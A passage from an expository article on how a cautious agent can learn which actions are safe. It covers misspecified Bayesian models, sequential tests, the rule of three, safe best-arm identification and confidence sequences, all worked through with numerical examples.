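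A small change to the model reverses this. If the nearly harmless version jams once in ten thousand uses instead of once in a billion, a typical thousand trials multiply the odds in its favour by about 207. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that this happens because the penalty for an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A few rare observations can therefore determine which hypothesis comes out most probable. Jewson adds that more data reduces the influence of a badly chosen prior, but generally not the effect of a misspecified model.

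Misspecification can also make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose the agent considers only the usual harmless and harmful versions of the shortcut, but the shortcut destroys the machine once in a thousand uses on average, for a reward of −20,000, and otherwise gives a reward of 1. Its mean reward is about −19. There is still a 61% chance that five hundred uses in a row will each give a reward of 1, and an agent that started with even odds on the two versions would then be more than 99% sure that the shortcut was harmless.

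A common fix is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1 before applying Bayes' rule, so that each observation counts for less. This helps when the model assumes the wrong spread. If an agent assumes normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 20, its 95% posterior intervals cover the true mean only about 8% of the time, however much data it collects. Setting w to 1/400 corrects their width. But reweighting can't add a hypothesis the model leaves out. In the example with the one-in-a-billion version, setting w to 0.1 means that a typical thousand trials multiply the odds by 1.8 instead of 436, so the agent takes more trials to become certain but still settles on the same wrong answer.

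### Randomness that remains when the distribution is known

Even if an agent is certain that the shortcut is harmful and that the stated probabilities are exact, it can't predict which use will jam the machine. This uncertainty is aleatoric, whereas uncertainty about which version it faces is epistemic.

After the hundred 1s, the agent has both kinds of uncertainty and can calculate how much each contributes to the variance of the next reward. The aleatoric part is the average of the two versions' variances, weighted by their probabilities. The harmless version has a probability of 73% and a variance of 0, and the harmful one has a probability of 27% and a variance of 400, so the average is about 107. The epistemic part is the variance between their means, 1 and −1.01, which is about 0.8.

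More than 99% of the variance is therefore aleatoric, and an agent that looked only at this ratio could wrongly conclude that it had little left to learn. The remaining 0.8 comes from uncertainty about whether the mean is above or below zero, which determines whether the agent should take the action at all. The figure of 107 is also uncertain, because the agent doesn't yet know whether the true variance is 0 or 400.

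### Caution in unfamiliar situations

So far the agent has been unsure about an action it has tried many times. It may also meet a situation unlike any it has seen, where its estimate is a guess based on familiar cases. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent could learn to act cautiously in such situations without a designer marking some actions as safe.

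In their first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten correspond to the digits and give a reward of 1 if they match the image and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which the researchers treat as asking for help, always gives 0.25. The agent learns from 60,000 digit images, then sees pictures of clothing or letters and receives no further rewards to learn from. No digit is right for a boot, so the sensible choice is the guaranteed 0.25. A conventional agent trains a single neural network to predict rewards and takes the action with the highest prediction. On the clothing images, it asks for help less than 2% of the time.

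The cautious method starts with 2,000 networks, each trained on the digits from different random starting weights and with the images in a different order. In each of a hundred rounds, it draws N networks at random, finds the k whose predictions are worst for the current policy, and shifts the policy towards actions that do better under those k. Setting k = 1 and N = 20 optimises the policy for something close to the worst case, while setting k = N maximises the average prediction.

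Suppose three networks are given an image of a boot and predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 for the label "7". The average, 0.57, is higher than the guaranteed 0.25 for asking for help, but the lowest prediction is not. In the 2021 version of the paper, the researchers explain why the networks agree about the reward for asking for help. That reward never varied during training, and training usually favours small weights, so every network learns to ignore the image and predict the constant. For the other actions, their predictions diverge on unfamiliar images.

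When the researchers optimised the policy for one unfamiliar image at a time, the most cautious version (1 of 20) asked for help on 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters. That was 46 and 69 times as often, respectively, as agents that acted on a single network's estimates. The letters it didn't ask about were mostly ones that look like digits, such as "o", "s" and "z". Caution made little difference on familiar digits, where all the policies classified between 96.9% and 99.4% of the test images correctly and the most cautious ones asked for help less than 2% of the time.

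The effect was much weaker when a single policy had to handle a collection of unfamiliar images. The most cautious version asked for help on only 29% of the clothing images, and the rate for letters was between 3% and 6%. In this setting, the method picks the networks that are worst on average over all the images, so it can overlook a network that predicts badly on one particular image.

Other tasks had no action that was always safe. In one, a higher-numbered digit label brought a larger reward if correct and a larger loss if wrong, and the more cautious policies chose lower-numbered labels for images of clothing. In another, asking for help gave a small reward when a signal showed that help was available and a loss otherwise. The cautious policies asked much more often than the others when help was available, and never asked when it wasn't. In a small driving simulation, obstacles appeared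 only beside the road during training, but later appeared on the road itself. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while policies that maximised the average prediction nearly always drove at full speed.

This caution depends on the amount of training data. When the researchers added some noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, the method no longer asked for help more often, because the networks hadn't learned that the 0.25 was reliable. With 10% of the digits, the caution returned and was stronger than with the full set.

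The method also assumes a known model of how the agent's actions change the state, so that only the rewards are uncertain. It relies on at least some of the networks predicting a bad outcome. After a hundred rewards of 1, none would, so the agent would try the shortcut again even at the most cautious setting.

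## How many observations tell two reward distributions apart

An agent that started with even odds still assigns a 27% probability to the harmful version of the second action after a hundred rewards of 1. More rewards of 1 will lower that probability, at a rate that depends on how much evidence each one provides.

### Evidence per observation

Suppose the true reward distribution is P and the agent wants to rule out a rival, Q. The likelihood ratio of a reward x is P(x)/Q(x), its probability under P divided by its probability under Q. Ratios from independent trials multiply, so their logarithms add, and the running total is the agent's evidence for P over Q. A single reward can raise or lower the total, but if P is true, it rises on average by

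KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

per trial, where the sum covers every possible reward. This is the KL divergence, the same quantity that determines which hypothesis a misspecified model settles on. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It also depends on more than their means: a single trial is enough to tell an action that always gives 1 from one that gives 102 or −100, even if their means are equal.

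The agent can declare for P once the likelihood ratio reaches 1/δ. To see why this limits the error, consider all the sequences of rewards that would lead the agent to stop and declare for P. Each is at least 1/δ times as probable under P as under Q. Their probabilities under P add up to at most 1, so under Q they add up to at most δ, which is therefore the largest possible chance of declaring for P when Q is true. The agent needs a total of ln(1/δ) and gains KL(P, Q) per trial on average, so it needs about

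n ≈ ln(1/δ) / KL(P, Q)

trials. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test can use fewer on average if it wrongly rejects Q with probability at most δ and is certain to reject it eventually when P is true. If the agent has to rule out a whole set of rivals, the divergence in the formula is the one to the nearest rival. The theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution and nothing about that distribution's shape.

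The formula also gives another way to see Bahadur and Savage's impossibility result. Suppose an action always gives a reward of 1, but rewards can in principle be arbitrarily negative. Then there are distributions with very low means whose divergence from the action's own distribution is as close to zero as we like, so no number of trials is enough to rule them all out.

### Wald's test and the 299 clean trials

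Abraham Wald introduced the standard procedure for choosing between two known candidates, P and Q, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each trial, the agent adds the log-likelihood ratio of P to Q for the observed reward to a running total. It chooses P if the total reaches an upper threshold, chooses Q if it reaches a lower one, and otherwise runs another trial. Thresholds of ln 20 and −ln 20, or about ±3, keep both error probabilities at or below 5%. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that no other test with error probabilities as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever candidate is true.

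In the running example, a reward of 1 has probability 1 if the action is harmless and 0.99 if it is harmful. Each such reward therefore adds ln(1/0.99), or 0.01005, to the evidence that the action is harmless. A reward of −200 is impossible if the action is harmless, so a single one proves it harmful. If there are no losses, the evidence reaches ln 20 after ln 20/0.01005 = 298.07 trials, which rounds up to 299. A direct calculation gives the same number, since 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495.

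A Bayesian agent adds its prior to the same total. Starting from even odds, it needs 293 trials without harm to bring the probability that the shortcut is harmful below 5%. If it knows that 90% of such shortcuts are harmful, it needs 512.

These trials are informative only because a harmful action might have caused a loss in any of them. A harmful action has about a 95% chance of causing at least one loss in 299 trials. The remaining 5% is the test's error rate, because a harmful action passes only if it never causes a loss. A designer who wants a smaller chance of approving a harmful action therefore has to accept a larger chance that such an action causes a loss during testing. If the designer allowed at most a 5% chance of a loss from a harmful action, the agent could run only five trials, and a harmful action would pass 95% of the time. Records of 299 earlier uses would be just as informative,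 though someone else would have taken the risk in those uses.

The agent can limit the damage by stopping after the first loss. With this rule, it tries a harmful action 95 times on average, for an expected total reward of −96. If the action is harmless, the same test yields a total reward of 299.

The formula underestimates the number of trials needed when evidence comes in rare, large amounts. Suppose the harmless version can also jam the machine, but only once in a billion uses. Each trial of a harmful action then adds an average of 0.151 to the evidence for the correct conclusion, so the formula gives about 20 trials. In fact the agent has to wait for the first jam, which takes a hundred trials on average. That jam adds 16 to the total when only 3 is needed, and this surplus makes up most of the 0.151 average. The longer wait is consistent with the result of Agrawal, Ramdas and Ram, which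 is a lower limit. Wald's test approaches that limit only when δ is so small that the agent needs several jams to reach a conclusion.

### Harms that have never happened

The 299 trials rule out one particular jam rate. An agent that doesn't know which rate to test for can instead calculate the highest rate that is still plausible, which was 2.95% after a hundred clean trials. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible rate after n clean trials is the q that satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact solution, q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). By this formula, if none of 20 patients has a given side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 13.9%.

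Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, the limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. This approximation gives 15% for 20 patients and 1% for 300. At 99% confidence, the limit is roughly 4.6/n. The number of harm-free trials needed is inversely proportional to the probability of harm being ruled out, so ruling out a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at 95% confidence takes about three million trials.

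Drug safety specialists use this "rule of three" for suspected side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. After 1,500 patients without a case, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 500 even if the true rate is one in a million, so the limit is a poor guide to the likely rate.

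The limit also holds only if the agent would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a sensor detects only half of all jams, the agent needs 598 trials without an alarm, instead of 299, to exclude a 1% jam rate. If a harm takes a year to appear, one-day trials won't reveal it, however many the agent runs.

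The shortcut's mean reward is negative if its jam rate is above 1 in 201. Ruling out every rate at or above that takes 601 clean trials. The same number is enough if the agent knows only that rewards lie between −200 and 1, because the zero-mean distribution that is hardest to rule out gives only rewards of 1 and −200. A shortcut that jams once in a thousand uses is well worth taking, but it has a 45% chance of failing this strict test by jamming at least once in 601 trials.

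### Success rates of 0.6 and 0.5

In many problems no single observation settles anything. Suppose an action succeeds with probability either 0.6 or 0.5, a pair of rates that experiments on language model agents have also used. A success adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 to the evidence for 0.6, and a failure subtracts ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. If the true rate is 0.6, the average gain is

0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.0201

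per trial, so the formula gives about 149 trials at δ = 0.05. If the true rate is 0.5, it gives 147. An experimenter who fixed the sample size beforehand would need about 265 trials to keep both errors at 5%. A sequential test is cheaper on average because it can stop early when the results happen to be clear.

The agent's problem is usually harder than this, because it has two arms, doesn't know either success rate and has to find the better arm. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, derived a lower bound on the number of trials for any procedure that errs with probability at most δ, whatever the two rates are. Their argument compares the true pair of arms with a rival pair in which the second arm is better. At δ = 0.05, the agent must name the first arm with probability at least 0.95 on the true pair and at most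 0.05 on the rival pair. Kaufmann and Cappé's analysis with Garivier shows that the observations must supply enough evidence to account for that difference:

E[N₁] KL(P₁, Q₁) + E[N₂] KL(P₂, Q₂) ≥ 0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.65

Here N₁ and N₂ are the number of times each arm is tried, the Ps are the arms' true reward distributions, and the Qs are the alternative distributions.

The inequality has to hold for every rival pair, so the nearest one determines the bound. In that pair, both rates are about 0.55 and the second is very slightly higher, which makes it closer than the pair with the two rates swapped. To exclude it, the agent has to distinguish 0.6 from 0.55 on one arm and 0.5 from 0.55 on the other. For normal distributions with the same variance σ², the divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ². A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of about 0.25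 at these rates, so each trial adds a divergence of about 0.05²/0.5 = 0.005, and the agent needs at least 2.65/0.005 = 530 trials in total.

Kaufmann and colleagues state the bound with the simpler but smaller term ln(1/(2.4δ)), which equals 2.12 here and gives 424 trials. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) keeps the term that equals 2.65 here, which gives 530. Both bounds are valid, so the true requirement is at least the larger one. Replacing the normal approximation with the exact divergences for successes and failures changes 530 to 524.

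Many of these trials are needed because the agent doesn't know the two rates. If it knew that one arm succeeded 60% of the time and the other 50%, and only had to find out which was which, Wald's test would need about 2σ²/gap² × ln(1/δ), or 150 trials. With unknown rates, the number rises to 8σ²/gap² × ln(1/δ), or 599, because the agent must also rule out the possibility that both arms succeed 55% of the time. Those rates are half as far from the true ones as the swapped rates are, and the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so ruling them out takes four times as many trials.

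Halving the gap between the arms quadruples the number of trials needed to tell them apart. At 5% error, the minimum rises from 530 for a gap of 0.1 to 2,120 for a gap of 0.05 and 53,000 for a gap of 0.01. Ruling out a rare loss takes fewer trials, because halving the loss rate only doubles the number of trials without a loss that are needed. But this applies only when the alternative is no losses at all. Distinguishing a 1% loss rate from a 2% one takes about 960 trials if the true rate is 1%, more than three times as many as distinguishing 1% from zero.

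### The cost of not knowing the gap

An agent that knew the gap could work out in advance roughly how much data it would need. Without that knowledge, it has to use a procedure that works for every gap, including very small ones. *Asymptotic Behavior of Expected Sample Size in Certain One Sided Tests* (Farrell, 1964) studies how much more data this requires.

Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues (2013), in *lil' UCB*, give an intuitive explanation. Suppose the agent adds up the differences between the two arms' rewards, scaled so that each difference has a standard deviation of 1. If the arms are equally good, the sum is a random walk with no drift. By the law of the iterated logarithm, such a walk keeps returning to distances of about √(2t ln ln t) from zero, where t is the number of steps. If the agent's threshold is lower than this, chance alone will eventually carry the sum across it. When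 one arm is better by Δ, the sum drifts by Δ per step and reaches that distance only after about

2 ln ln(1/Δ²) / Δ²

steps. Farrell's theorem makes this precise for normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1. If a test finds the sign of an unknown mean Δ with error at most δ for every nonzero Δ, then there are arbitrarily small values of Δ for which its average sample size is close to (2 − 4δ) ln ln(1/Δ²)/Δ², or more.

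The double logarithm grows extremely slowly. When the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, 1/Δ² grows 10,000-fold, while ln ln(1/Δ²) rises only from 1.53 to 2.63. So in practice, a small gap adds far more to the number of observations needed than not knowing its size does. Agrawal and colleagues show that the extra factor appears whenever the possible true distributions come arbitrarily close, in a sense they define, to the hypothesis the agent must rule out, not just when rewards are normal or follow another distribution with a simple formula. For bounded rewards, they also construct tests that match this factor.

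### More than two actions

With many arms, the agent has to show that each of the others is worse than the best one. For normal rewards, Garivier and Kaufmann's bound is the 2.65 from before multiplied by a characteristic time, which lies between one and two times

Σ 2σ²/Δₐ²

where Δₐ is the distance from arm a to the best arm. The best arm itself also contributes a term, with its distance to the runner-up as the gap. Close competitors therefore account for most of the cost.

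Suppose four arms have success rates of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Solving Garivier and Kaufmann's equations with a variance of 0.25 gives a minimum of about 584 trials, only 54 more than for the first two arms alone. The most efficient allocation uses 267 trials on the best arm, 263 on the second best, 38 on the third and 16 on the worst. If instead one arm has a rate of 0.6 and nine have 0.5, the minimum is 2,120 trials, and a quarter of them should go to the best arm. Some algorithms come close to these minimums when δ is small.

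Even the worst arm needs some trials. The agent must rule out an environment where only that arm's distribution is different and the arm is the best one, and it can do so only by trying the arm. With a success rate of 0.3 against 0.6, this takes at least 15 trials on average. If a failure injures someone, a designer would most want to avoid these trials, but an agent with no other information about the arm can't identify the best action without them.

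### Adding a safety limit

Sometimes an agent can learn about a dangerous action from a milder version of it. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, use the example of a scientist comparing several drugs. In each trial the scientist chooses a drug and a dose, then measures the benefit and the side effect, both with random noise. The average benefit is θ times the dose and the average side effect is μ times the dose, where θ and μ are unknown and differ between drugs. The average side effect must not exceed a known limit γ, so a drug's highest safe dose is γ/μ, and its average benefit at that dose is γθ/μ. The aim is to find the drug for which this benefit is largest.

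For noise with a variance of 1 and no other cap on the dose, they prove that the expected number of trials is at least

(2/3) ln(1/(2.4δ)) × Σ (1 + θ*²/μ*² + θᵢ²/μᵢ²)/Δᵢ²

The sum covers every drug except the best, whose values are marked with a star. Δᵢ is the difference in benefit between the best drug and drug i when each is at its highest safe dose. The 1 in the numerator accounts for the observations ordinarily needed to show that a drug is inferior, and the other two terms account for those needed to locate the safety threshold. These two terms depend on θ/μ because an error of ε in the measured side effect shifts the estimated safe dose by ε/μ, and the benefit at that dose by εθ/μ.

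For example, suppose two drugs have benefits of 1 and 0.9 at their highest safe doses, and the limit is 1. The numerator is 1 + 1 + 0.81 = 2.81, so the lower bound at δ = 0.05 is 397 trials. Without the two extra terms, which account for locating the threshold, it would be 141.

This bound applies even to a scientist who may use any safe dose from the first trial. A real scientist would have to start from a low dose known to be safe and raise it gradually. Wang and colleagues show that a cautious procedure like this can still match the bound up to constant and logarithmic factors, plus a number of extra trials that doesn't grow as the drugs become harder to tell apart. But their safety limit applies to the average side effect at each dose, so a dose can satisfy it and still carry a small chance of a disastrous reaction. The bound and the matching procedure also assume that the benefit and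 the side effect are proportional to the dose. For drugs whose effects simply increase with the dose, Wang and colleagues give a second procedure, which needs a known limit on how steeply the side effect can rise. The shortcut in the running example has no milder version that could be tried first to learn the risk of a jam without taking that risk.

In other problems, the safety limit applies only to the action the agent finally recommends. Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, consider drug developers who can measure potency in one experiment and toxicity in another. A drug is feasible if it meets every safety requirement. The developers can reject an inferior drug by showing either that it is unsafe or that it is less potent than a feasible one, and the lower bound on the number of tests depends on whichever is easier to show. They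 can reject a drug more potent than the best feasible one only by showing that it is unsafe. They must test the best drug for both safety and potency, unless no other drug is feasible, in which case testing its safety is enough.

Suppose developers want the most potent drug with toxicity below 0.5, and each measurement has a variance of 1. Drug A has a potency of 0.6 and a toxicity of 0.3. Drug B has a potency of 0.5 and a toxicity of 0.9, so it is easier to reject for its toxicity. Drug C has a potency of 0.2 and a toxicity of 0.55, so it is easier to reject for its low potency. A's toxicity is 0.2 below the limit, B's is 0.4 above it, and C's potency is 0.4 below A's. Each comparison contributes one over the squared distance, for a total of 25 + 6.25 + 6.25 = 37.5. Cai and Kandasamy's lower bound is this total times 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)), or 159 measurements at δ = 0.05. Determining which drugs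 are safe first would take at least 1,829 measurements, because C's toxicity is only 0.05 above the limit and would contribute 400 to the total. Finding the most potent drug first and then checking its toxicity would take at least 981.

*Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025) extends the problem to several objectives, such as different immune responses to a vaccine. The agent looks for every feasible option that no other feasible option beats on all objectives. Here too, finding the feasible options first and comparing them afterwards can be arbitrarily inefficient. In one version, the agent must also give a valid reason for each rejection, as a clinical trial might require. An option that is both unsafe and inferior can be rejected for either reason, and the lower bound depends on the set of reasons that is easiest to establish.

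Neither paper limits the harm done during the search. A toxicity measurement counts as one observation whether the drug is harmless or deadly, which is reasonable for tests on cells in a dish but not on patients.

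## Stopping rules that stay valid under constant checking

An agent seldom knows beforehand how many trials it needs, because the number depends on the gap it is trying to measure. It can instead check the results after every trial and stop once they are decisive. But if it stops as soon as an ordinary 95% interval excludes some value, it will be wrong far more often than 5% of the time.

### The cost of looking repeatedly

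Suppose two actions have the same mean reward. After each batch of trials, the agent computes a 95% interval for the difference between their means, and it declares a winner as soon as the interval excludes zero. If it checks only once, it declares a false winner 5% of the time. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, shows that this error rate rises to 14% with five checks, 19% with ten, 37% with a hundred and 53% with a thousand. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a study with a hundred checks and found false positives 37.6% of the time.

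The ordinary interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. The law of the iterated logarithm, described in the previous section, implies that chance alone will eventually carry the average further than that from the true mean. An agent that keeps checking will therefore see a false winner at some point. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that, under typical conditions, such an agent is certain to make this error eventually.

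Watching many quantities at once makes this worse. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) simulated predictions of a rare event's risk for 40 profiles, all exactly at the decision threshold. At least one ordinary interval wrongly excluded the threshold in 18.9% of runs at a single look and in 76.2% over 20 looks.

The test of 299 clean trials in the running example stays valid under constant checking because a harmful shortcut has only one chance to pass. It stops being valid if a technician adjusts the machine after each jam and the agent restarts its count from zero. If the adjustments do nothing, a harmful shortcut is certain to produce 299 clean trials in a row eventually, after about 1,900 trials and 19 jams on average, and the agent will then approve it.

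Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had examined their results along the way, mostly without an agreed rule for stopping. His remedy was to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter significance threshold at each one. With ten looks, testing at the 1.06% level each time keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. The threshold depends on the number of looks, so an agent that checks after every trial, with no planned last trial, can't use this correction.

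### Confidence sequences

An agent can check its results after every trial and still limit its error rate if it treats the test as a bet. Suppose it wants to show that the shortcut's mean reward is above 0, and it knows that no reward is below −200. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies the stake by 1 + X/400 after each reward X. A reward of 1 multiplies the stake by 1.0025, and a jam, which has a reward of −200, halves it. If the true mean is 0 or less, the stake doesn't grow on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The agent can therefore approve the shortcut as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of approving one whose true mean is 0 or less.

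Reaching 20 takes 1,200 clean trials, about twice the 601 of the strict test in the previous section. In return, a jam no longer ends the test. It costs about 278 further clean trials. A shortcut that jams once in a thousand uses, which the strict test rejects 45% of the time, now passes after about 1,660 trials on average. (The strict test is the same bet with X/200 in place of X/400, so a single jam wipes out the stake.)

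Statisticians call the value of such a stake an e-value. In Patra and Jha's simulation, the e-value test they chose gave false positives in 2.2% of studies over the same hundred looks.

A confidence sequence extends this idea from one hypothesis to all of them. The agent in effect bets against every possible mean at once, and at each moment its interval contains the means that no bet has yet refuted. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true mean, at every sample size. An ordinary procedure promises only that each interval, taken by itself, has that probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give an explicit formula for rewards that are sub-Gaussian with a scale of 1. After t observations, the interval is

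average ± 1.7 √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t)

At t = 100 and α = 0.05, this is the average ± 0.40, whereas the ordinary interval for a standard deviation of 1 is ± 0.196. The formula is convenient but not the tightest available. Howard and colleagues also describe a normal mixture, which averages over bets of many sizes. Tuned for samples of about this size, it gives ± 0.30. Because it must stay valid whenever the data are checked, it needs about 250 observations to become as narrow as the ordinary interval is at 100.

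The guarantee held in simulation. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) reports 2,000 runs of 10,000 normal observations each, in which a 95% normal mixture excluded the true mean at some point in 61 runs, or 3%. When the true standard deviation was half the assumed one, the mixture never excluded the true mean, so its intervals were wider than necessary. Assuming too small a scale is more dangerous, as the shortcut showed earlier. With the valid scale of 100.5, the explicit formula gives an interval of ± 40 after a hundred trials, compared with ± 27 for an interval checked only once.

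Empirical Bernstein sequences apply to bounded rewards and use the variance in the data to set their width. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives one whose width shrinks roughly in proportion to √(ln t / t).

Most experiments have a limited length, and protection at sample sizes beyond it is wasted. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) constructs intervals that are valid under constant checking only between a starting sample size and a fixed multiple of it. For checking between 100 and 1,000 observations, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 2.84 standard errors either side of the average, compared with 3.04 to 3.27 for the normal mixture above. The guarantee is approximate and improves as the starting sample grows. It suits the shortcut badly, because even a hundred clean trials would give a standard error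 of 0.

An agent can also monitor a policy it hasn't yet tried by using off-policy evaluation, which estimates the policy's value from data collected under another policy. This lets the agent keep acting safely while it gathers evidence about the alternative. In 2026, Bongers, at the Dutch research centre CWI, reported a confidence sequence for this problem, based on the large-sample approach of *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021). In a small grid-world game, the ordinary confidence interval missed the true value at several sample sizes, while the sequence kept its cumulative error within the chosen limit. The method still needs the recorded behaviour to overlap with that of the new policy, and Bongers explains that this overlap can shrink exponentially as the number of decision steps grows.

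### Successive elimination

Garivier and Kaufmann use three rules to find the best of several actions with error probability at most δ: a sampling rule that selects the next action to try, a stopping rule that determines when there is enough evidence, and a decision rule that selects the answer. A well-designed stopping rule keeps the error probability within δ under any sampling rule. A designer can therefore make the agent try a suspect action less often without weakening the guarantee, although the agent may take longer to finish.

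Successive elimination has the simplest sampling rule, which is to try every remaining action once per round. The agent drops an action when the top of its confidence interval falls below the bottom of the leading action's interval, and it recommends the last action left. The intervals must hold for every action and every round at once. *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits* (2015) does this by allowing each of d actions an error probability of 6δ/(π²m²d) in round m. Because 1/m² sums to π²/6 over all rounds, the total error probability is at most δ.

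Take three actions that succeed 60%, 50% and 30% of the time, with δ = 0.05. For rewards of 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality turns those error allowances into an interval of

average ± √(ln(π²m²/0.05) / (2m))

after m rounds. If the averages stay close to the true rates, the agent drops the 30% action when the half-width falls below half the gap of 0.3, which happens after 382 rounds. The 50% action survives until round 4,415. The agent makes about 9,200 trials in all, and the theoretical minimum from the previous section's formula is 546.

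Crude intervals cause part of the excess. With Howard and colleagues' formula, adjusted for three actions and rewards of 0 or 1, the agent eliminates the worst action after about 207 rounds and a second action after about 1,950, and the total falls to about 4,100 trials. It still tries the worst action about 207 times, when an ideal allocation would need about 16. If a failure injures someone, these extra trials are a serious fault in the sampling rule, and tighter intervals only partly fix it.

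### Track-and-Stop

Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop algorithm allocates trials where they are most useful. For any set of success rates, the best division of trials among the actions makes every wrong answer equally hard to mistake for the right one. In the three-action example, the shares are 48.6%, 48.5% and 2.9%. The agent doesn't know the true rates, so it calculates the shares from its current averages and tries whichever action is furthest behind its target share.

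Used alone, this rule can fail as the greedy algorithm does. A few unlucky failures can cut an action's target share to almost nothing, and the agent then never collects the data that would correct its mistake. Track-and-Stop therefore makes the agent try any action it has tried fewer than √t − K/2 times, where t is the number of trials so far and K is the number of actions.

The stopping rule is a generalised likelihood ratio test. For the leader a and each rival b, the agent compares the best explanation of the data in which a is better with the best explanation in which b is at least as good. In the second explanation, both actions have the same success rate, the pooled average m. The logarithm of the ratio is

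Z = N(a) KL(avg(a), m) + N(b) KL(avg(b), m)

where N is the number of trials of each action, avg is its average, and KL is the divergence between success rates. The agent stops when Z exceeds ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) for every rival. The δ in this threshold sets the error rate, and the t pays for constant checking.

Suppose the agent has tried the two leading actions 500 times each, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The pooled average is 0.55, and Z is about 5.1. This is below the threshold of about 11.3, so the agent continues. If its averages stay near the true rates, it stops after roughly 2,500 trials, about 72 of them on the worst action.

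Garivier and Kaufmann proved that this threshold keeps the error at or below δ for rewards of 0 or 1, whatever the sampling rule. They also proved that as δ goes to 0, the average number of trials divided by ln(1/δ) approaches the smallest value that any valid procedure can achieve. This second result applies only in the limit. At δ = 0.05, the 2,500 trials in the example are more than four times the minimum of 546. At δ = 10⁻²⁰, the same calculation gives about 11,700 trials against a minimum of 9,500, because the ln t in the threshold becomes smaller relative to ln(1/δ).

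Their simulations, with δ = 0.1, help to separate the benefit of the test from that of the sampling shares. With success rates of 0.5, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.4, Track-and-Stop needed 4,052 trials on average. Elimination needed 9,590 when it compared separate intervals but only 4,516 when it used the likelihood ratio test, so most of the saving came from the test. In another problem, where one action succeeded 30% of the time and four succeeded between 18% and 21% of the time, Track-and-Stop needed 1,406 trials, elimination with separate intervals needed 3,334, and elimination with the likelihood ratio test needed 3,078. The shares mattered more there because elimination has to try its last two candidates equally often.

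Elimination can still improve the stopping rule. *On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification* (2022) proves that an agent can discard each rival answer once there is enough evidence against it, and that, under the same sampling rule, this agent never stops later than one that waits to reject all the rivals together.

### Finding an action that is good enough

Much of this effort goes into separating the best action from a close second, but often the agent only needs an action whose mean reward is above some threshold, such as the reward for declining. Jourdan and Réda (2023) study this easier task in *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification*. For normal rewards with variance σ² and small δ, the minimum number of trials is about 2σ² ln(1/δ)/Δ², where Δ is the amount by which the highest mean reward exceeds the threshold.

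With the same three actions and a threshold of 0.45, the 60% action is 0.15 above the threshold, and the formula gives about 22 ln(1/δ) trials. Finding the best action takes about 206 ln(1/δ), because the agent also has to establish that the 50% action is worse. If the threshold is 0.65, no action reaches it, and the agent has to rule out all three. That takes about 226 ln(1/δ) trials, mostly on the 60% action because it is only 0.05 below the threshold.

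Jourdan and Réda's sampling rule scores each action by subtracting the threshold from its average reward and multiplying the result by the square root of its number of trials. The agent tries the action with the highest score. If some average is above the threshold, the agent keeps testing the action with the strongest evidence of being above it. If every average is below, the scores are negative, and the agent tries the action with the weakest evidence of being below it. The rule tends to avoid clearly bad actions, which is attractive when trials can do harm. As with the drug doses, though, an action whose mean is above the threshold can still cause rare disasters.

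### Three aims, three times to stop

The procedures so far fix the error rate and let the number of trials vary. An agent with a fixed budget instead stops when it has used all its trials and names the action that looks best. If it tries the 60% and 50% actions a hundred times each, it names the wrong one about 8% of the time. The agent can't know this error rate because it depends on the unknown gap between the actions, and a smaller gap would make an error more likely. It therefore can't guarantee that its answer has a small chance of being wrong.

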